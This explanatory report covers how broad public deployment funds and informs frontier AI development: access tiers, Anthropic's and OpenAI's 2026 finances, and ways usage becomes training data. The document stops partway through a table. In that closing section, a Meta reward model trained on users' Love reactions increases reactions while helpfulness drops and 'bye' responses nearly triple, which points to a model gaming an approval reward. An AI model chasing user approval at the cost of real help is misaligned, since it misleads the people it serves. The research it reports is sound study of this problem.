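# What Broad Public Deployment Does for Frontier AI Development

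## What broad public deployment is and how it differs from other ways of using a model

Broad public deployment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available to anyone who signs up or pays, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. OpenAI and rivals such as Anthropic and Google build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and offer the public access to many of them, either free or for a fee. A company could instead keep a powerful model for its own engineers or share it with only a few partners. This raises the question of what public use adds to the development of better models, and whether a developer could get the same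 thing some other way.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a general-purpose model. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes mistakes the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network influence one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but does not yet suit any particular product.

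In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. The reward can come from people's judgements of the answers, or from an automatic check where the task has a verifiable result, as in mathematics and programming. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. According to the same report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from making models larger.

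The developer then builds the model into a system that people can use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The question of release arises only at this point. Once people start using the system, the developer has to run the model again for every request. Engineers call this serving, or inference, and it takes chips and electricity for as long as the product exists.

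Development continues after release. Developers gather feedback from users, look for faults and train the model further, usually without repeating pre-training. In practice, the stages of development overlap. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so the money and information a developer gets after release affect whether and how it builds the next one.

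### Who may use the model, and on whose computers

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own systems, found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. The main forms of deployment differ in who may use the model and whether it runs on the developer's machines or the user's.

Internal deployment means making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization" (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). It differs from development because the system is already doing useful work. Employees often get a version with fewer safeguards than the public would, sometimes one trained to comply with any request, and the company may let it read private code or start training runs. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described giving some of its staff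 a model trained to work on long tasks. The company saw failures that its tests had missed, paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access to a limited group. Many models are deployed internally before they are released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public got it.

In a restricted release, the developer gives the model to selected outside organisations or vetted users. OpenAI first released GPT-3, its 2020 language model, this way. According to the company's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), GPT-3 started as a private beta with a small user base, and OpenAI at first reviewed what customers planned to build and capped how much text they could process.

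In broad public deployment, the developer lets in anyone who accepts the terms instead of choosing its users. Access can be free or paid. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts both as public and reserves the word "gated" for releases in which the developer picks the people. Public access can still have limits. When OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API, it opened sign-up to individuals in supported countries, and its usage rules continued to apply.

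In both restricted release and broad public deployment, the model usually stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch how people use it, enforce rules and cut off individual users. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the term in its proposal for tiers of access.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so people can download the model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Meta cannot see what they do with it or take it back. It also receives no fees or usage records from people who run the model themselves, so it mostly loses two of the returns that a hosted product brings. A developer can try to restrict who downloads the weights, but Solaiman considers such restrictions unreliable because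 people share files. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Availability and use

A model can be open to everyone and still have few users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permission to use a model from the other things a person needs to make use of it: money and hardware, an interface that matches their skills, and a model that does what they want (in the right language, for instance). Llama 3.1 405B is free to download, but by the paper's estimate, the chips needed to run it cost at least $200,000 for a compressed version and $300,000 at its original precision, not including servers and electricity.

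ChatGPT is the more telling case, because neither price nor permission alone had kept people from using the model. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike recalled that the same basic models had been on the company's API for almost a year before the chatbot appeared. OpenAI had ended the API's waiting list by March 2022, so for at least eight months people in supported countries could sign up and use something close to ChatGPT, but far fewer did than later used the chatbot. Leike's colleague John Schulman said that the models' raw capabilities barely differed on standard tests and that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Most of what changed in November 2022 was how people got access to the model, though the chatbot was also free and OpenAI had added conversational training data, which its researchers said helped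 a good deal.

### From GPT-2 to 1.2 billion weekly users

The modern argument over release began with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. The company at first withheld the language model for fear of malicious use, then published it in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Researchers disagreed about whether the caution made sense.

Large companies became more guarded in the years that followed. Solaiman charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers tended to share language models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, the adjustable numbers in the network) and to close or limit access to more powerful ones. Outsiders could read about Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher but could not use them. OpenAI took a middle course with GPT-3, opening its API to developers and researchers in June 2020 while keeping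 the weights private. It loosened access as it grew more confident that it could detect misuse.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reports that in mid-November 2022 OpenAI's workers learned they had two weeks to release "Chat with GPT-3.5", and that some were confused because the company had spent the year working towards GPT-4. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect feedback and show the model's strengths and weaknesses. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), the service had 100 million users in January 2023 by some estimates, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever.

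That early number was an outside estimate of monthly users. OpenAI's own counts of weekly users, tabulated in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. The count passed 1 billion in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to OpenAI remarks reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. OpenAI's latest figures, from a press briefing on 2 December 2026, are "more than 1.2 billion" weekly users and over 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The paying total combines business seats and personal subscriptions, so it only roughly implies that one user in twelve pays.

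Not every frontier developer has an audience this large. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, Mediasat reports. Counts of customers and weekly users measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to show that companies with audiences of very different sizes can compete at the frontier.

### Four functions and three questions

Broad public deployment may help a developer in four ways. Subscriptions, fees and the investment that a growing business attracts help pay for training. Users generate data (conversations, ratings, edits, retries and task outcomes) that developers can use for post-training. Users also try things that the company's testers did not think of, which reveals strengths and weaknesses that the tests missed. Finally, as firms, schools and governments adopt the technology, they change their habits around it. Economists call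 this spread into actual use diffusion.

OpenAI's public case for iterative deployment covers only part of this. Under that policy, the company releases successively stronger models and learns from each before releasing the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it justifies the policy by what it learns about safety and misuse, the time society gets to adapt, and the benefits people receive. Those three reasons don't include money or training data, though a business would obviously want both.

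Each function could depend on the public to a different degree, and three questions help to measure how much. The first is whether the function needs outside users at all. If the developer's employees would do, the company can rely on internal deployment. The second is whether it needs many outside users. If a few selected partners would do, the company can choose a restricted release. The third is whether it needs the newest model. If an older one would serve as well, the company can sell that and hold back its best.

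Some faults can be found without outside users. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to shorten a contract, notices that it has dropped the final clause, and reports this to the company, whose engineers reproduce the fault and fix it. An employee could have found the same kind of fault, as OpenAI's staff did with the model for long tasks. But employees doing honest work are unlikely to discover some kinds of misuse. By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, and some of the misuse, such as sending spam for dubious medical products, had not featured prominently in its risk assessments.

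One careful person is enough to catch the missing clause in the contract. A thousand more reports of it might lead the engineers to give it higher priority, but the engineers would learn little new about the fault. Having many users helps when a fault is so rare that a single user would probably never encounter it, or when the developer wants to know how common it is.

People can find some faults without using the newest model. If the app cuts off long documents before the model receives them, for example, people using last year's model will find the problem just as well. But if a fault arose in the latest round of training, only users of the latest model can find it.

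ChatGPT's launch is a larger test of this last question. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so it already had a stronger model when it opened ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. Enormous numbers of people came to use the older model. Nobody can say how many more a free GPT-4 would have drawn, and most people at the time had no better chatbot to compare ChatGPT with.

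## How paying users and their growth finance training

Broad public deployment brings a developer money in two ways. Customers pay to use the model, and the developer can spend what remains after serving costs on training the next one. Investors also provide money because they expect the number of customers and their spending to grow, and they often invest years before the sales that are supposed to justify it.

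The best evidence on both comes from Anthropic, the first major frontier developer to list on a stock exchange. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October, and an amended version with newer figures followed on 2 November.

### Why the bill for training comes first

A developer pays for months of research and training before it can sell a model, and it has to order the chips even earlier. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Some of this spending may produce nothing. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

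Because of this timing, a company can lose money even when every one of its models is profitable. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model in its first year. In the second year, customers pay $3 billion to use the model, and serving them costs $1 billion. The remaining $2 billion is twice the training cost. But the developer also spends $5 billion that year training a successor, so it reports a $3 billion loss. If the successor brings in $10 billion after serving costs in the third year, and the developer spends $20 billion training the next model, the loss grows to $10 billion, even though each finished model brought in twice its training cost.

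The losses stop once the current model earns more than the next one costs, either because sales have outgrown training budgets or because the developer has stopped raising those budgets. Until then, investors have to cover the gap. The example assumes that each model sells for a full year. If a rival released a better model after four months, the first model might not earn back its $1 billion.

Outsiders cannot check whether any individual Anthropic model pays for itself. The company does not disclose how it decides to divide its computing capacity among training, research and serving. Its accounts do show how much customers contributed overall.

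### What Anthropic's customers covered

Tom's Hardware compared the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Revenue and serving costs come from the prospectus, while Tom's Hardware estimated the figures for free access and for training, research and internal use. The third row is revenue minus serving costs.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
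| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Left after serving | $0.14 billion | $13.91 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In early 2025, revenue from customers who used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was little more than the cost of serving them. The remaining $0.14 billion covered at most 12% of training, research and internal costs, which were at least $1.20 billion. A year later, the remainder was $13.91 billion, more than twice the estimated $5.93 billion for those costs.

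Revenue had grown fourteenfold while the cost of serving had slightly more than doubled. Better efficiency probably explains part of the difference. But Anthropic also had too few chips to meet demand, and Tom's Hardware points out that the shortage limited its spending on serving.

Other costs make the improvement look smaller. Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the split between serving and research costs depends on an allocation rule that outsiders can't inspect. If the company counted some shared costs as research, serving would look cheaper than it is. The $5.93 billion also includes the cost of Anthropic's own staff using Claude, so not all of it paid for new models.

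Companies that resell Claude also keep a fee. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 85% after serving costs alone. That 66% was about $10.7 billion, well above the estimated training bill. In the first half of 2025, it kept only 2%, or roughly $20 million. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 because it also had to pay for free access and everything else, including staff, which by subtraction cost more than $5 billion.

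Headlines reported a far larger loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but most of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record that increase as a loss. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the charge at $72.4 billion and explains that it was not cash spent on running the business.

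The amended filing added unaudited third-quarter results. Revenue reached $16.96 billion, bringing the total for the first nine months of 2026 to $33.24 billion, compared with about $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. But Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of chip capacity rented at short notice, along with $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

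### What investors paid for

Before 2026, investors covered most of Anthropic's operating costs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, with operating losses of $2.98 billion and $8.06 billion. Customers therefore paid a little under a third of the company's operating costs over those two years.

Yet Anthropic raised far more than it needed to cover those losses. It had taken in $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts the money still in hand at $131 billion, so Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of investors' money. The rest presumably helps persuade suppliers that Anthropic can pay for chips they have yet to deliver.

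Anthropic then raised a further $79.4 billion or so in its IPO on 18 November 2026 by selling over 956 million new shares at $83 each, as reported in NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Existing shareholders sold about 23 million more shares in the offering and kept the proceeds, so the often-quoted total of $81.3 billion overstates what Anthropic received. The $79.4 billion would pay for more than six years of training, research and internal use at the early 2026 rate, but Anthropic's costs are rising too fast for it to last that long.

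Investors were buying expected growth. Anthropic reports its growth to them partly through run-rate revenue, which National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) defines as usage fees from the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. This projects the latest month's revenue over a full year, so the figure can rise or fall quickly. It reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

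Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after the company showed them financial details, according to *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters article in The Standard. The shares went on sale at a price close to the lower valuation, then rose enough on the first day of trading to bring the company's value back to about $2 trillion.

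### Suppliers who are also investors

Several of Anthropic's investors are companies that it pays for computing capacity. Critics call this circular financing, because the money these companies invest can return to them as payment for their data centres. Amazon, for example, has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more on certain conditions, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

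Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, deduct a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic described the three firms as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warned that they can see its prices and could favour their own models.

Suppliers were apparently still investing at the time of the listing. Head Topics reports a separate $26 billion share sale to a group that included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft.

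Circular deals make real demand harder to judge. Part of a supplier's revenue may come from money it invested in its customer, and that revenue may then lead others to invest. If Claude's sales fell short of expectations, Amazon could lose Anthropic as a major customer while its stake in the company also lost value.

Even if Amazon invests all it has promised, the total of $33 billion is less than a third of the $110 billion that Anthropic owes it. The rest has to come from people and companies that use Claude, or from other investors who expect those users to pay. A supplier's investment can let a company buy some years earlier than its revenue would allow, but it can't replace revenue from customers for long.

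### OpenAI and the cost of free users

OpenAI has many more users than Anthropic but is further from covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* takes these figures from documents the company had shown to investors.

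These figures are unaudited, and the "adjusted" loss leaves out some costs. Share-based pay came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which also cautions that an operating loss is not the same as the cash a company uses up. OpenAI's numbers also call for care because in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

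Investors kept funding OpenAI despite its losses. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). That $11 billion roughly equals one quarter's adjusted operating loss. The valuation was about 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue in October. Anthropic's listing price was about 18 times its run-rate revenue, and the first day of trading raised that to about 25. Investors therefore valued a dollar of OpenAI's sales about as highly as a dollar of Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI spends more than two dollars for each one it earns, so its investors must be counting on something other than present profit.

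More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, based on figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and OpenAI pays for every request they send.

Some free users later subscribe. Others bring in money by seeing advertisements, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026. By August, it said that advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about a dollar for each of its more than 900 million free users, and only about 2.5% of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Advertising revenue would have to grow many times over before it could pay for much training.

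Anthropic's free access cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, about 7% of its spending on compute. OpenAI's share is hard to estimate. It is probably larger because many more of its users don't pay, but the number of users is a poor guide to cost, since a developer can limit each person's use and answer simple requests with smaller models.

Businesses now bring in more money than the mass audience, even at OpenAI, which is best known for a free chatbot. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now make up over half of revenue.

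### Too few chips for customers and training

Customers' payments fund training, but serving them uses chips that the developer could have used to train models. This conflict is greater when chips are scarce, and Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, moving $1 billion of computing capacity from research to serving would have brought in nearly $7 billion more. The true gain would probably have been smaller, because the customers willing to pay most were presumably already getting what they wanted. Despite this incentive to give customers more compute, Anthropic put about two and a half times as much into training, research and internal use as into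 serving.

A company that stops training soon has an outdated product. Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. It also warned that allocating its compute poorly could leave it with uncompetitive models or badly served customers. A developer therefore can't devote all its compute to either training or serving customers. If it neglects customers, they may move to a rival, taking away revenue that would have funded the next year's training.

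Serving models more efficiently frees some chips for other work. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 while preserving the company's margins. If so, each task must also have become cheaper to serve.

When demand exceeds its computing capacity, Anthropic can also rent more at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, but at a significantly higher price. Compute cost it $9.9 billion that quarter, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It earned about $1.71 in revenue for each dollar spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity soon.

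### Contracts that outlast the customers

To escape the shortage, Anthropic has ordered large amounts of computing capacity. Published totals range from $320 billion to almost $900 billion because they count different things. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) distinguishes the basis of that figure from later tallies. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a higher figure of up to $567 billion. That total consists of $417 billion in agreements and up to $150 billion for capacity due between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

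Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the October filing and got a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. That total mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates.

In the November amendment, Anthropic itself reported a total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including some that it signed after 30 September. A table in the same document lists only about $320 billion of obligations. National Law Review notes that both totals exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under arrangements without a fixed price.

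Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in payments due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. It mostly cannot cancel these commitments. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of use, and can leave those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. However, either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

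Anthropic has made long-term commitments to pay for compute, but its customers have made no similar commitments to Anthropic. Most of its revenue depends on usage and falls as soon as customers send fewer requests. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a threat to the company's margins.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's plan would leave it short of money if sales stopped growing. The $131 billion it held in June and the $79.4 billion from its share sale add up to about $210 billion, which is around $237 billion less than it owes before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level until then, customers would pay about $290 billion, but at recent rates roughly a third of that would go to resellers' fees, staff and other costs. The remaining $190 billion or so would not cover the gap.

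If customers left, the company would have more chips available for training but less money to pay for them. It could turn to investors again, but it would have just failed to deliver the growth they had funded.

There were some grounds for concern about revenue growth in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes business customers questioning their AI bills in June, and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings below 10%. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, but grew by 47% from the second to the third. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) raised the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products was approaching saturation. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion during October, which is evidence against saturation, at least for now.

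### Does frontier training need the public?

These finances only partly support the conclusion that nobody could train frontier models without selling them widely. The argument for it makes three partly correct claims, which are that developers need revenue because training costs more than any patron will give, that enough revenue can come only from a great many customers, and that those customers will pay only for the newest model.

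A very rich patron or a government could probably afford the hundreds of millions of dollars that a single model costs. Staying at the frontier costs much more, because the developer has to keep paying for experiments, staff and successor models. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on training, research and internal use in half a year. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations, and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed more capital.

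Investors will provide much more money than donors, but they want a return. They sometimes invest before a company has any sales, and Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A developer might also hope to earn money from a model it keeps in-house. Both possibilities weaken the link between training and public use, although neither has yet financed spending on Anthropic's scale.

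A handful of partners would not have covered Anthropic's costs, but the company may not need tens of millions of customers either. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, or some $8 billion, while compute alone cost almost $19 billion. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over the previous year, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. The company also reported that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much, so much of its growth came from organisations it already served.

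A restricted release to several thousand businesses might therefore bring in much of the money, but it would be hard to choose the right ones. A year earlier, only about 950 customers spent $100,000 or more, and Anthropic could hardly have known which others would join them. Open sign-up lets customers start small and show through their spending how valuable the model is to them.

Customers seem to notice when a rival has a better model. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to complaints about several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions claims that summer habits reduced use. In the same quarter, demand for OpenAI's recent models helped raise its revenue from software developers.

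Plenty of paid work does not require the most capable model. In October, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra for repetitive jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models. ChatGPT became popular while OpenAI was still withholding the stronger GPT-4. Customers probably want a model that is competitive with others on the market. A developer that held back its best model could lose business to a rival that did not, but if all developers held back, customers would have no better alternative and older models could keep earning money.

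Google, Meta and DeepSeek are counterexamples to the argument because they could finance training without revenue from AI customers. Google and Meta earn most of their income from advertising and can use the profits to train models. Meta could even afford to give away the weights of its Llama models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work with trading profits.

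None of the three companies does without the public altogether. All have offered AI models to the public, and Google and Meta have large advertising businesses because billions of people use their other products. Support from another business also lasts only as long as its owners want to give it. The three cases show only that a developer with another large source of income can choose how widely to release a model without putting its training budget at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to fund their training.

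A company can finance its own AI work by supplying its rivals. SpaceXAI is due to receive up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic for the use of Nvidia chips, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Google has a contract with Anthropic worth at least $114.5 billion. People who pay for Claude therefore also help pay for the data centres of two companies that train competing models.

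## How use is turned into training data

Developers can seldom train on raw records of customer use. A stored conversation contains the model's answer and whatever the person did next, but usually not the right answer or even a clear sign of whether the model's answer was good. Someone who closes the window after one reply may have got what they wanted or given up.

A developer therefore has to convert the record into something a training procedure can use, such as an example to imitate or a score. The conversion greatly affects how much the model gains.

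### InstructGPT and its customers' prompts

Much of current practice goes back to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company collected prompts that customers had sent through its API and added others written by paid labellers. The labellers wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labellers then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it further, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

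On prompts like those customers sent, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The customers supplied only the prompts, and paid workers judged the answers. It's easier to hire people to judge answers than to hire people who will ask what the public would ask. OpenAI published this work eight months before it launched ChatGPT, so it didn't need a mass audience to collect useful prompts.

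### What people reveal when they use a model

A rating is the easiest signal to interpret, but few people leave one. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, called a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) found that about one message in a thousand received one.

People reveal more through how they follow up on a response. If someone asks for a summary and then writes "shorter, please", the first summary was probably too long. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave feedback or clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, users gave feedback to get a better answer in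 83% of messages.

Programmers show what they think of a coding assistant's suggestions by keeping or deleting them. GitHub at first optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the share of suggestions that people accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to also count the characters that people accepted and kept, and reported a 20% increase in that number.

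Even inaction can count as a signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reconstruction of a system that learns from programmers' responses to code suggestions. The editor logs a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they only stopped to answer the phone.

A request is informative even if the person never reacts to the answer. If many people ask a model to turn scanned invoices into spreadsheets, the developer learns that the task matters and can pay experts to produce good examples. Real requests are also varied, although the advantage over purpose-built data can be small. Jin and colleagues measured how much requests differ from one another and scored WildChat at 0.865, compared with 0.848 and 0.751 for two widely used sets of annotated data.

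An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, leaves a longer record. It includes the agent's commands, the resulting error messages and often the outcome. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play text-based games without being told the rules and write down lessons from their attempts. The researchers then trained each model to play as if it had the lessons in front of it. Over repeated rounds of play and training, the models won more often. But the experiment covered only two simple games and involved no real users.

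Outcomes can also matter more for training than the work that produced them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, on interactions with AI-generated websites instead of on their code. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised a small model's win rate by 6.7 percentage points among websites that loaded successfully. A developer could use the same approach when it can observe a finished application but not its code.

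### One corrected line of code, from the editor to the next release

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that takes 20% off a price. The model suggests multiplying the price by the discount, which would charge $20 for a $100 item. The programmer accepts the line, notices the mistake and changes it to multiply by one minus the discount, which gives $80.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent trains its code-completion tool, CodeBuddy, on corrections like this. As the programmer types, the editor keeps sending the model the code before and after the cursor. The system uses these two blocks to mark the gap the programmer is filling. When the programmer moves to another file or changes either block, the system takes whatever is now in the gap as the final version. It recovers the corrected discount line this way, without anyone rating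 the completion.

Before training on the record, a developer has to check that the user's settings and the customer's contract allow it, and remove private information. Tencent uses a language model to filter out samples that contain personal data, malicious code or passwords written into a program. This filter would keep the discount line but remove a line containing the shop's database password.

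Tencent then selects the samples the model is likely to learn from. It keeps fewer very short completions, such as closing brackets, because the model already handles them well. It also keeps fewer very long completions and odd edits, such as large pastes. Some samples teach the model to suggest nothing. With 50,000 samples, the best mix was one such sample for every ten that contained code, because a higher share made the model offer suggestions too rarely.

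The programmer may have written ten more lines in the gap after fixing the first. A second use of a language model therefore cuts the text back to what the programmer needed when the suggestion appeared, which in this case is the corrected line. That line becomes the training target. If c₁, c₂ and so on are its tokens (the words and fragments that a model processes), training minimises

−Σₜ log P(cₜ | code before, code after, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

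Training makes each token of the corrected line more probable, given the surrounding code and the tokens before it. The formula does not include the model's mistaken line.

Tencent guides these choices with offline benchmarks and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions at the same time. A version that does well can replace the old one, so the next programmer who writes a discount function should be more likely to see the right line.

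At the time of the study, over 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used CodeBuddy each day and generated roughly 2.7 million requests. The main training set contained only 50,000 samples. Users accepted 25.7% of suggestions from a model trained on ordinary human-written data, and over five months that share rose to 35.7%. Among outside users it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than the habits of one company's staff. The tool's share of all code written at Tencent Cloud rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The team also kept improving its filters and the mix of samples during those months, so the gains reflect that work as well as the users' corrections.

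### A reward model fitted to Love reactions

Tencent could use the corrected code as a training target because programmers had written it. Most chatbot users don't write better answers, so developers need other ways to learn from them.

Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, reduced each user's reaction to a yes or no. They collected a million chatbot responses, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and raised the share with a Love reaction from 0.1% to 10% so that the model would see enough positive cases. They then trained a reward model to estimate p, the probability that a response would receive a Love reaction. If s is 1 for a response that received one and 0 for a response that did not, training minimises

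−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

This penalty is largest when the reward model is confident and wrong.

The team used p as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. People seldom love a refusal, even a proper one, so the team combined p with rewards for helpfulness and safety based on the judgements of paid annotators:

0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × Love

Each reward applied to its own set of prompts. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one while penalizing it for drifting too far from the starting model. Meta trained three versions that differed only in w, then tested each on at least a million prompts from live users.

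| Weight on Love (w) | Love reactions from live users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
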